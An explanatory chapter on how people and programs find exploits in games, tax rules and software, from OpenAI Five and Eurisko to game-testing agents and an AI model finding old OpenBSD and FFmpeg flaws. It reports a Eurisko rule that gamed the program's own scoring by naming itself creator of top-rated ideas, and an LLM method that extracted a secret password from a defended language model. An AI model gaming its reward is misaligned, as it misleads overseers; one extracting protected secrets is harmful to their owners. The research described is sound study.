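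### How people beat OpenAI Five

OpenAI invited the public to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, from 18 to 21 April 2019. According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that human teams abandoned as wins for OpenAI Five. Excluding these, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

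People needed time to find a way to win. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came after 459 games, about six hours into the trial. But one team then won ten games in a row, and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Ten consecutive wins could hardly have been luck when other teams won so rarely. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so a method that worked once could work again.

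According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins avoided large fights and attacked buildings in separate parts of the map. The players made their own base hard to destroy by killing OpenAI Five's minor troops before these could reach it, since buildings in Dota 2 take much less damage when the attacker has no such troops nearby. They used invisibility to escape after attacking a building. Once they had exposed the enemy's main building, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

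Dota 2 players already knew these tactics, though it took a good team to combine them. They probably worked by avoiding the large group battles that, according to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five relied on heavily. Copies of it playing each other would therefore seldom have faced an opponent who refused to fight. At 45 minutes a game, the whole competitive trial amounted to at most seven and a half months of match time, compared with some 45,000 years in training.

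Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written game programs. He acknowledged elsewhere that OpenAI Five's rule-based parts were a clear weakness, which more training would not remove, but thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility. The trial is only moderate evidence that OpenAI Five had no simple weakness like KataGo's, because players had four days to look for one and an agent trained against the fixed program could have searched far longer.

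### Leagues and best responses

OpenAI Five's practice against its past versions gave it some protection against forgotten strategies. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the program met it with probability pᵢ, proportional to exp(qᵢ). Whenever the current version beat it, the score changed to

qᵢ − 0.01/(N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for how seldom the program meets some opponents, so a score falls on average in proportion to how often the current version would win. Opponents that are still difficult therefore come up more often. But every opponent is a version that self-play has already produced, so if none of them refuses to fight, the program gets no practice against that strategy.

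DeepMind's league for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, added agents whose job was to find weaknesses.

1. The main agents play against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against opponents that often beat them.
2. Main exploiters train to beat the main agents. They don't need to be good against anyone else.
3. League exploiters train against past members of the whole league, to find weaknesses that many agents share.
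4. The league regularly saves fixed copies of its agents as future opponents. Exploiters often restart from a network trained on human games, so that they can look for a different weakness.

AlphaStar's high ranking does not show how much the exploiters contributed, because AlphaStar also learned from human games. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar's training used statistics from those games to guide decisions such as the order in which to construct buildings. The designers widened the search this way, by exposing the agents to a range of openings that people had already found useful.

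KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence, which resemble a small league with one exploiter at a time, did not prevent new attacks. A larger league with several exploiters might do better, but it can only defend against weaknesses its exploiters find.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, organise the search more systematically. The method starts with a few strategies and repeats three steps:

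1. Play all the strategies against each other and record the results in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a mixture of strategies for the opponent, usually an equilibrium of the strategies found so far.
3. Train a new agent to beat this mixture, and add it to the table.

Suppose the method starts with only Rush in the invented game of Rush, Expand, Defend and Hidden. The first new agent might learn Defend, which beats Rush. The equilibrium of these two is to always play Defend, so the next agent might learn Expand, which beats Defend. The equilibrium of all three is an even mixture, which only Hidden can beat. The next agent therefore can't make progress by returning to an old strategy, as it can in plain self-play, and training strongly rewards finding Hidden. If the agent still fails to find it, the method may stop and treat the three known strategies as the solution.

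Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues and PSRO may be more robust than self-play, though they require more computing. Tseng and colleagues think PSRO might discover strategies like the ring attack and train the program to resist them. Neither team tested its suggestion, and Zahavy and colleagues' results in chess give some reason for doubt. They found that more advanced ways of choosing opponents brought no substantial gain over self-play or PSRO, and suggest that chess has too few cycles for the choice of opponent to matter much.

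### Rewarding different ways to play

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, encouraged variety directly by training a team of AlphaZero players in chess. All the players share one network, which receives an extra input saying which player it should be. One player tries only to win. The others also receive a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from those that the most similar teammate uses. Each of these players' total reward is

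r = (1 − λ) × bonus + λ × result,

where λ sets the importance of winning. The size of the bonus depends on the factor 1 − (D/L)³, where D is the distance between the two players' average piece placements and L is the distance the designers want. At half that distance the factor is 0.875, and at the full distance it is zero, which leaves the player free to concentrate on winning. Beyond that it becomes negative and pulls the players together again. This keeps a player from becoming different by making absurd moves.

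The players developed different pawn structures and opening preferences. The best one was 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. A method of choosing among the players' moves raised the team's advantage to 50 points, or an expected score of about 57%. The team was stronger partly because different players were better in different openings.

Zahavy and colleagues also tested the team on five sets of puzzles that are hard for computers, most of which people can solve. The team solved significantly more than AlphaZero. One measure counts a puzzle as solved if any player on the team finds the answer, so it doesn't test whether the team would choose that answer in a game. Methods that have to choose one answer without knowing the solution kept some of the improvement. Several ordinary AlphaZero networks, trained separately with different random numbers, also solved more puzzles between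 them than one did. Training the same program twice can therefore add useful variety, even if its general knowledge of chess develops in much the same order each time.

Quality-diversity search takes this approach further by collecting many good strategies that differ from each other. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, explain the contrast: self-play looks for the most robust strategy, not for every way to beat a given opponent. The best-known quality-diversity method, MAP-Elites, works like this:

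1. The designer chooses some features of behaviour, such as the size of an army and the time of its first attack, and divides the possible combinations into cells.
2. The program takes a stored strategy and changes it at random.
3. It plays the new strategy, then records its score and the cell it belongs to.
4. It keeps the new strategy if the cell is empty or if the new strategy scores better than the one already there.

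A poor strategy can survive if it is the best of its kind. This helps with the plan described earlier, in which three unusual moves help only when played together and an ordinary learner tries all three about once in a million attempts. If the cells separate strategies by how many of these moves they contain, the program keeps a version with one move, then a version with two. Each step needs only one more change, so the program would typically find the full plan within a few hundred attempts. But if the cells were badly chosen, nothing would make it keep the intermediate versions.

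Novelty search, an older method, keeps any strategy that is different enough from earlier ones, regardless of score. It can escape a local optimum but may collect many useless strategies, much as the hide-and-seek agents rewarded for novelty spent their time in uninteresting new states.

In a contest, what counts as a good or different strategy depends on the opponent. Anne and colleagues therefore use a method that alternates between the two sides. It builds a collection of strategies for one side against a fixed set of opponents, then selects some of those strategies as opponents for the other side and repeats the process. On three small games, including Pong and a cat-and-mouse chase, the method found better and more varied strategies when a tournament helped to select the opponents. One selection method chose opponents against which the other side's strategies ranked differently, since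 two opponents that are hard for the same strategies probably pose the same problem.

Researchers can also use quality-diversity search to look for weaknesses in a finished program. MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares with the KataGo attack, searches for situations in which a trained agent fails, and it has been used on a simulated football game. It doesn't train an attacker, so it needs much less computation. But an opponent can't use a weakness it finds to win without first bringing the situation about. KataGo's trouble with rings, for example, wasn't a way to win until the attacker learned to create them.

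### Strategies written as programs

These methods usually change a strategy in small steps. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) tested three versions of a method that allows much larger changes by having a language model write each strategy as a computer program. A program that drives in circles can become one that follows a wave-shaped path or plans several moves ahead.

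In the simplest version, each side has one program, and the two sides take turns improving theirs. On each turn, the language model receives both programs and the result of their contest, then rewrites that side's program to do better. The second version, a form of novelty search, gives the model several earlier programs and has it write one that differs from them. Other software turns the new program's text into a list of 64 numbers and finds the stored programs with the most similar lists. The language model then judges whether the new program is really different from those. If it is, the method keeps it, however badly it plays.

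The third version combines the other two. It keeps every new program, but if a program is too similar to a stored one, the two compete for the place. It works like MAP-Elites, except that nobody has to choose the features in advance. It could therefore recognise a kind of strategy the designers had not thought of, provided the language model detects the difference.

One test was Car Tag, a game in which one player tries to catch the other. The first and third versions both found programs that beat strong human-designed strategies, and the third gave the best results overall. In the other test, an attacking program tried to get a secret password out of a language model. The method broke through six increasingly strong levels of defence, then wrote fixes for the weaknesses it had found.

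The language model supplies a lot of human knowledge, which helps the method but may also limit it. Many of the Car Tag programs used techniques that computer scientists already knew, such as tree search and Q-learning. The method is therefore good at applying known ideas where nobody has tried them, but these tests don't show whether it would find a strategy as unfamiliar as the ring attack. The KataGo attacker found that strategy without learning from human games, though it needed far more attempts than a language model would normally get.

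## Field use: searching rules and software for hidden exploits

Game designers, lawmakers and programmers write rules whose consequences they can't fully foresee, and they want to find exploits before the public does. Programs have helped people search for exploits since at least 1981, when Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won a national war-game tournament with a fleet that he and his program Eurisko had designed.

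### Eurisko's 96 slow ships

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that each player in the game Traveller had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships. Designing a ship involved some 50 choices with about ten options each, which makes around 10⁵⁰ possible designs. The game's makers had concluded from a mathematical model that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. Most players brought a fleet of that kind, and Lenat gave Eurisko a similar one to start from.

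Lenat (1983), in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*, describes how the program improved this fleet.

1. It changed the number of ships, their size, armour or weapons, at first at random.
2. It simulated a battle between the new fleet and an earlier one.
3. It compared the two fleets and proposed general rules that would favour the winner, such as "smaller ships are better". It checked these against earlier battles.
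4. It used the surviving rules to guide the next changes. If three designs beat each other in a circle, it kept them all at a lower rating and tried something very different.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle against 20 large ships, it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

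Eurisko found some parts of the fleet by accident. In one simulated battle, the losing side's only survivor was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. Eurisko then added a rule to include one such ship. In the last round of the tournament, Lenat pointed out that he could leave this ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and start the battle again as often as he liked. His opponent gave up.

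Eurisko also exploited a loophole in the rule that a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one human player had found much of the main idea. But people could test few fleets by hand, because most tournament battles took two to four hours. Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles in 1,300 hours of computing. Playing that many by hand, at three hours each, would have taken a person 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time play. Lenat adds that people had explored the game's rules very little and mostly designed fleets that would make sense in real warfare.

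Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, but neither could have won alone. The 60/40 split is his own estimate, and it would be hard to check without a run in which he didn't intervene.

The organisers then banned repairs and, as Lenat told Johnson, published the 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko could not have designed a fleet from scratch in that time, but some of its general rules still applied, such as choosing values close to an extreme but not at it. Most ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the previous year's fleet, and Lenat won again. The organisers told him they would end the tournaments if he won in 1983, so he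 stopped competing.

### Agents that test video games

Game studios now use agents for a more routine version of this search. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) to explore a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, elevators and difficult jumps. The agents earned nothing for playing well. Their reward for reaching a spot with N recorded visits was

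R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500),

so a new spot was worth about 0.5 and a spot with 500 visits was worth nothing. The agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours, while agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas.

The trained agents found all the traps the researchers had planted to freeze a character in place, and several faults nobody had planted. In one, a character got stuck between two objects until the physics code threw it into the sky and out of the map. The researchers had built the map for the experiment, so players had not had years to find these faults first. Coverage also counted only the places an agent visited, so an agent could cover the whole map and still miss a bug that depends on what it does in a place.

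Agents have also found new bugs in commercial games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Wuji, a 2019 program that found three new bugs in combat games. The developers confirmed all three. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested TITAN, an agent based on a language model, on two large online role-playing games, one that had been out for more than five years and one for ten. Three professional testers who had not worked on these games did the same 20 tasks as TITAN.

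The testers completed every task, and TITAN completed 95% of them. But TITAN visited 72% of the recorded kinds of situation in one game and 74% in the other, compared with 27% and 41% for the testers. It also found 15 bugs, while the testers found three or five, depending on which of the study's tables is correct. The coverage figures for single tasks in the second game also do not quite match the stated averages, but the difference between TITAN and the testers is large despite these inconsistencies.

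Four of the bugs TITAN found were previously unknown. In one, a task to defeat six enemies could end after five. TITAN had interrupted the fighting to do something else, while the testers simply defeated all six. In another, the game froze if the player used an item through an on-screen button instead of the inventory. These are cases of search bias, since the testers could easily have done the same things but took the expected route.

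It is less clear that millions of players had missed these bugs. The studios update such games often, so the bugs may have been recent, and players may have seen them without reporting them. About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false, so people still had to check them. The studios have nevertheless adopted TITAN to test eight games or game projects.

### Many exploits, not just the best one

An agent that tries to win tends to settle on one good exploit and stop looking for others. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper. The agents could use only actions available to human players, and their reaction speed was limited. In 20 separate training runs, nine agents learned one kind of shot from the left of the goal and the other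 11 learned a backhand shot from the right.

The researchers then trained agents one after another and stopped rewarding each new agent for goals like those of its predecessors. A shot counted as the same if it was of the same type as an earlier one and was taken within two metres of it. In ten rounds, which took 14 hours on one computer, the researchers found the two familiar strategies and eight others. A longer experiment produced fewer new strategies as it went on, with only three in its last 11 rounds.

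Six of the strategies matched exploits that EA's human testers had already found. The agents were playing an outdated version of the game that still contained them. The experiment therefore shows that agents can repeat some of the testers' work, but not that they find exploits the testers miss. The agents surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. The software recorded a strategy only when an agent shot, so at first it did not exclude these goals from later rounds.

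In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) at Riot Games had general-purpose language models play an unpublished role-playing game, so the models could not have read about its solutions during training. The researchers planted one fault in each of 48 quests and asked the models to complete the quests and report anything wrong. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the planted faults. Astra also found 11 faults that nobody had planted. Another model, which could read the game's code, confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports.

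Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of testing, since a complete playthrough with one of the cheaper models typically cost $0.69. Simple instructions also changed what the agents explored. An agent told to win through heroic conquest fought the Goblin King, while one told to avoid conflict finished the game by diplomacy. A studio can therefore increase the share of unusual attempts by asking for them, although each instruction covers only a style of play that somebody has thought of.

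Even the best models missed 17 of the 48 planted faults, and no human testers took part for comparison. The agents also used commands such as "talk to this character" instead of pressing buttons, so they would miss many faults in the controls, including the kind that speedrunners try to trigger with fast or badly timed input.

### Trying new rules before people play them

Designers also want to know whether a game is balanced, meaning that no side or option has too large an advantage. Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert (2025), in *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rearrange the tiles of two-player levels, rewarding it when simulated games came closer to a target such as equal win rates. *RuleSmith* (2026) describes a similar search over 12 settings of a small civilisation game with two unequal sides. Language models played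 both sides, and three separate searches found settings with nearly even win rates in tests of 200 and 300 games.

Even 300 games leave a margin of error of almost six percentage points either way. A more basic problem is that the result depends on which strategies the simulated players know. If they knew only Rush, Expand and Defend, the invented game would appear perfectly balanced.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used stronger players in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. With the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, they chose nine small changes to the rules of chess and trained AlphaZero from scratch for each. Each version played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. The table shows some of the results. White's score counts a draw as half a win.

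| Rules | White's score, 1 second a move | White's score, 1 minute a move | Games in which the new move occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% | – |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | – |
| Pawns may always advance two squares ("torpedo") | 56.8% | 54.0% | 94% |
| Pawns may move sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% |
| Pawns may move back | 51.1% | 50.1% | 96.3% |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 52.5% |

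Torpedo chess clearly gives White a larger advantage. Most of the other differences at one minute a move are small enough to be due to chance. Draws became more common with more thinking time under every set of rules, so these variants may all be draws with perfect play.

A small rule change can also ruin a particular opening. When pawns may move sideways, Black does badly with the Chigorin Defence, which is playable in ordinary chess. White won every game in a small sample at one minute a move. White wins by slowly building up advantages rather than by a quick trap, so people might have needed many games to notice the weakness.

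Tomašev and colleagues say that AlphaZero can simulate the equivalent of decades of human play in a day. Most of the chess variants they tested already existed under other names, but nobody had studied them closely. Two grandmasters played a match without castling in December 2019, and 89% of the games in a no-castling tournament the next month had a winner. For the other variants, little human play existed to compare with AlphaZero's. The researchers suggest that rules that produce fewer draws in AlphaZero's games may do the same in human games, but they did not test this. Self-play also left KataGo with a weakness that it never corrected by itself, so a variant that looks balanced in self-play may still contain a strong strategy that neither side tried.

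### Taxes as a game

Tax law resembles a game in that people choose their actions partly for the result they will get under the rules. The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues presented in 2020, is a simulated economy where learning agents gather materials, trade and build houses while another program learns to set tax rates. The agents learned to shift income between tax years to pay less tax.

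Concentrating income in one year lowers the total tax when the rate on additional income falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. A worker who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 50. Accountants have long known this kind of trick, so the agents only rediscovered it. Finding it still helps the person designing the schedule see the problem before any real taxpayer uses it.

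Erik Hemberg and colleagues searched for more complicated schemes in *Detecting tax evasion* (2016). One population of programs evolved sequences of transactions that reduced tax, and a second evolved rules for deciding which transactions to audit. The two populations kept adapting to each other in cycles, much as players do in simple self-play. The researchers demonstrated the method on a known tax shelter. In *Shelter Check* (2022), Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed using language models to look for shelters in tax legislation, which would spare researchers from translating every rule into code. Neither paper is evidence that a machine has found a valuable new shelter in real law.

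### Flaws that went unnoticed for decades

The evidence from software is much stronger. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw could have let an attacker crash computers remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic's staff chose what to examine and set up the search, and people checked serious findings before reporting them to the developers.

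The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. Such tools typically feed a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and wait for it to fail. The language model could read the code, identify a possible flaw, and test for it. In the discovery formula, this means far fewer tries, each with a much better chance of success.

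A flaw's age doesn't show how hard people looked for it. Much old code gets little attention, and an expert who suspected that part of OpenBSD might have found the flaw in a day. But people had the opportunity and a strong reason to look, since OpenBSD's developers are known for reviewing their code carefully.

### What carries over from games

Software is a good target for this kind of search because the tester can run the real program. A crash found in testing can also happen to users if their settings are the same. Eurisko had a similar advantage, since the written rules of Traveller were the whole game. But its discoveries were useless for designing real warships, as Lenat acknowledged, because they depended on unrealistic details of the rules. Similarly, an exploit found in a simulated economy may only show where the simulation differs from the real one.

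Tax law is harder to simulate because people interpret it. A court can reject a transaction that follows the wording of the law but has no purpose except to avoid tax. A program that checks only the wording would report an exploit that does not work. Taxpayers also react to each other and to the authorities, so a scheme may stop working once many people use it.

A search also needs a score that measures what the searcher wants. Memory errors and crashes are easy to recognise automatically, but whether a hockey shot is an exploit or good play depends on the designer's intention, so Fuchs and colleagues leave that decision to people. Johnson describes a Eurisko rule that exploited the program's own scoring system. The rule looked for the most highly rated new ideas and entered itself as their creator, which kept raising its own rating although it did nothing useful.

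Failed attempts must also have few consequences. A game agent can die millions of times, and a software tester can crash a copy of a program repeatedly. Nobody can test thousands of tax schemes on a real tax authority or try out harmful strategies in a real market, so searches in those areas must rely on a simulation or on reasoning about the written rules.

Finally, the rules must stay the same long enough for the results to be useful. Eurisko's general lessons still applied after the rules changed in 1982, but many of its best designs no longer worked. The hockey agents were more fragile, since even a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour could disrupt their play. Language models are better suited to games that change every week because they don't need retraining for each version. Maniar and Banatt also turned a successful playthrough into a fixed script that completed the whole game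 in 7.6 minutes without a language model. A studio can rerun such a script on every new version at little cost, though it checks only one route.

### What a clean test can rule out

The 3/n limit on how often players could meet an unseen glitch also applies to an agent's clean tests. If each try finds a certain exploit with probability p, all n tries miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the limit:

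p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tries, the 95% upper bound is about three finds per 10,000 tries. If each match counts as one try, players could still find the exploit up to 3,000 times on average in ten million matches. A game as popular as chess on Lichess reaches that many matches in about four days. The studio would need 30 million clean tries to lower the upper bound to one expected find in ten million matches. Even one find can spread the exploit if the player shares a video of it.

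The tries also have to be independent. Ten thousand games by one trained agent may be little more than one try if the agent plays them all the same way. In the hockey experiment, counting training runs makes more sense. All 20 ordinary runs ended in one of two strategies, so the chance that such a run ends in a third is probably below 14%.

That bound is correct for ordinary training runs, but we can infer little from it about other ways of searching. Once the researchers stopped rewarding the familiar strategies, the agents found eight more in ten rounds. Human players may also get bored with a shot or try odd ones to impress their friends, and the bound from an agent's tests applies to them only if they search as the agent did. In FFmpeg, a more extreme example, five million clean runs of one line would put the bound at 0.6 per million, but only for the kinds of input that the testing tools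 produced.

If a tester notices only two out of every three exploits it triggers, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.5/n, and the 3,000 possible finds become 4,500. Planted faults, like those in the Riot Games study, are a practical way to estimate how much a tester overlooks. The estimate may be too optimistic, though, because people can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

A search that finds no exploit after a repair also doesn't prove that the repair worked. Fuchs and colleagues found that two long searches of the same game produced mostly similar strategies, but each found at least one that the other missed. If a search finds a certain exploit half the time and the repair has failed, one new search will still miss the exploit half the time, and five in a row will all miss it about 3% of the time. A tester can usually check the repair faster by repeating the original exploit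 by hand.
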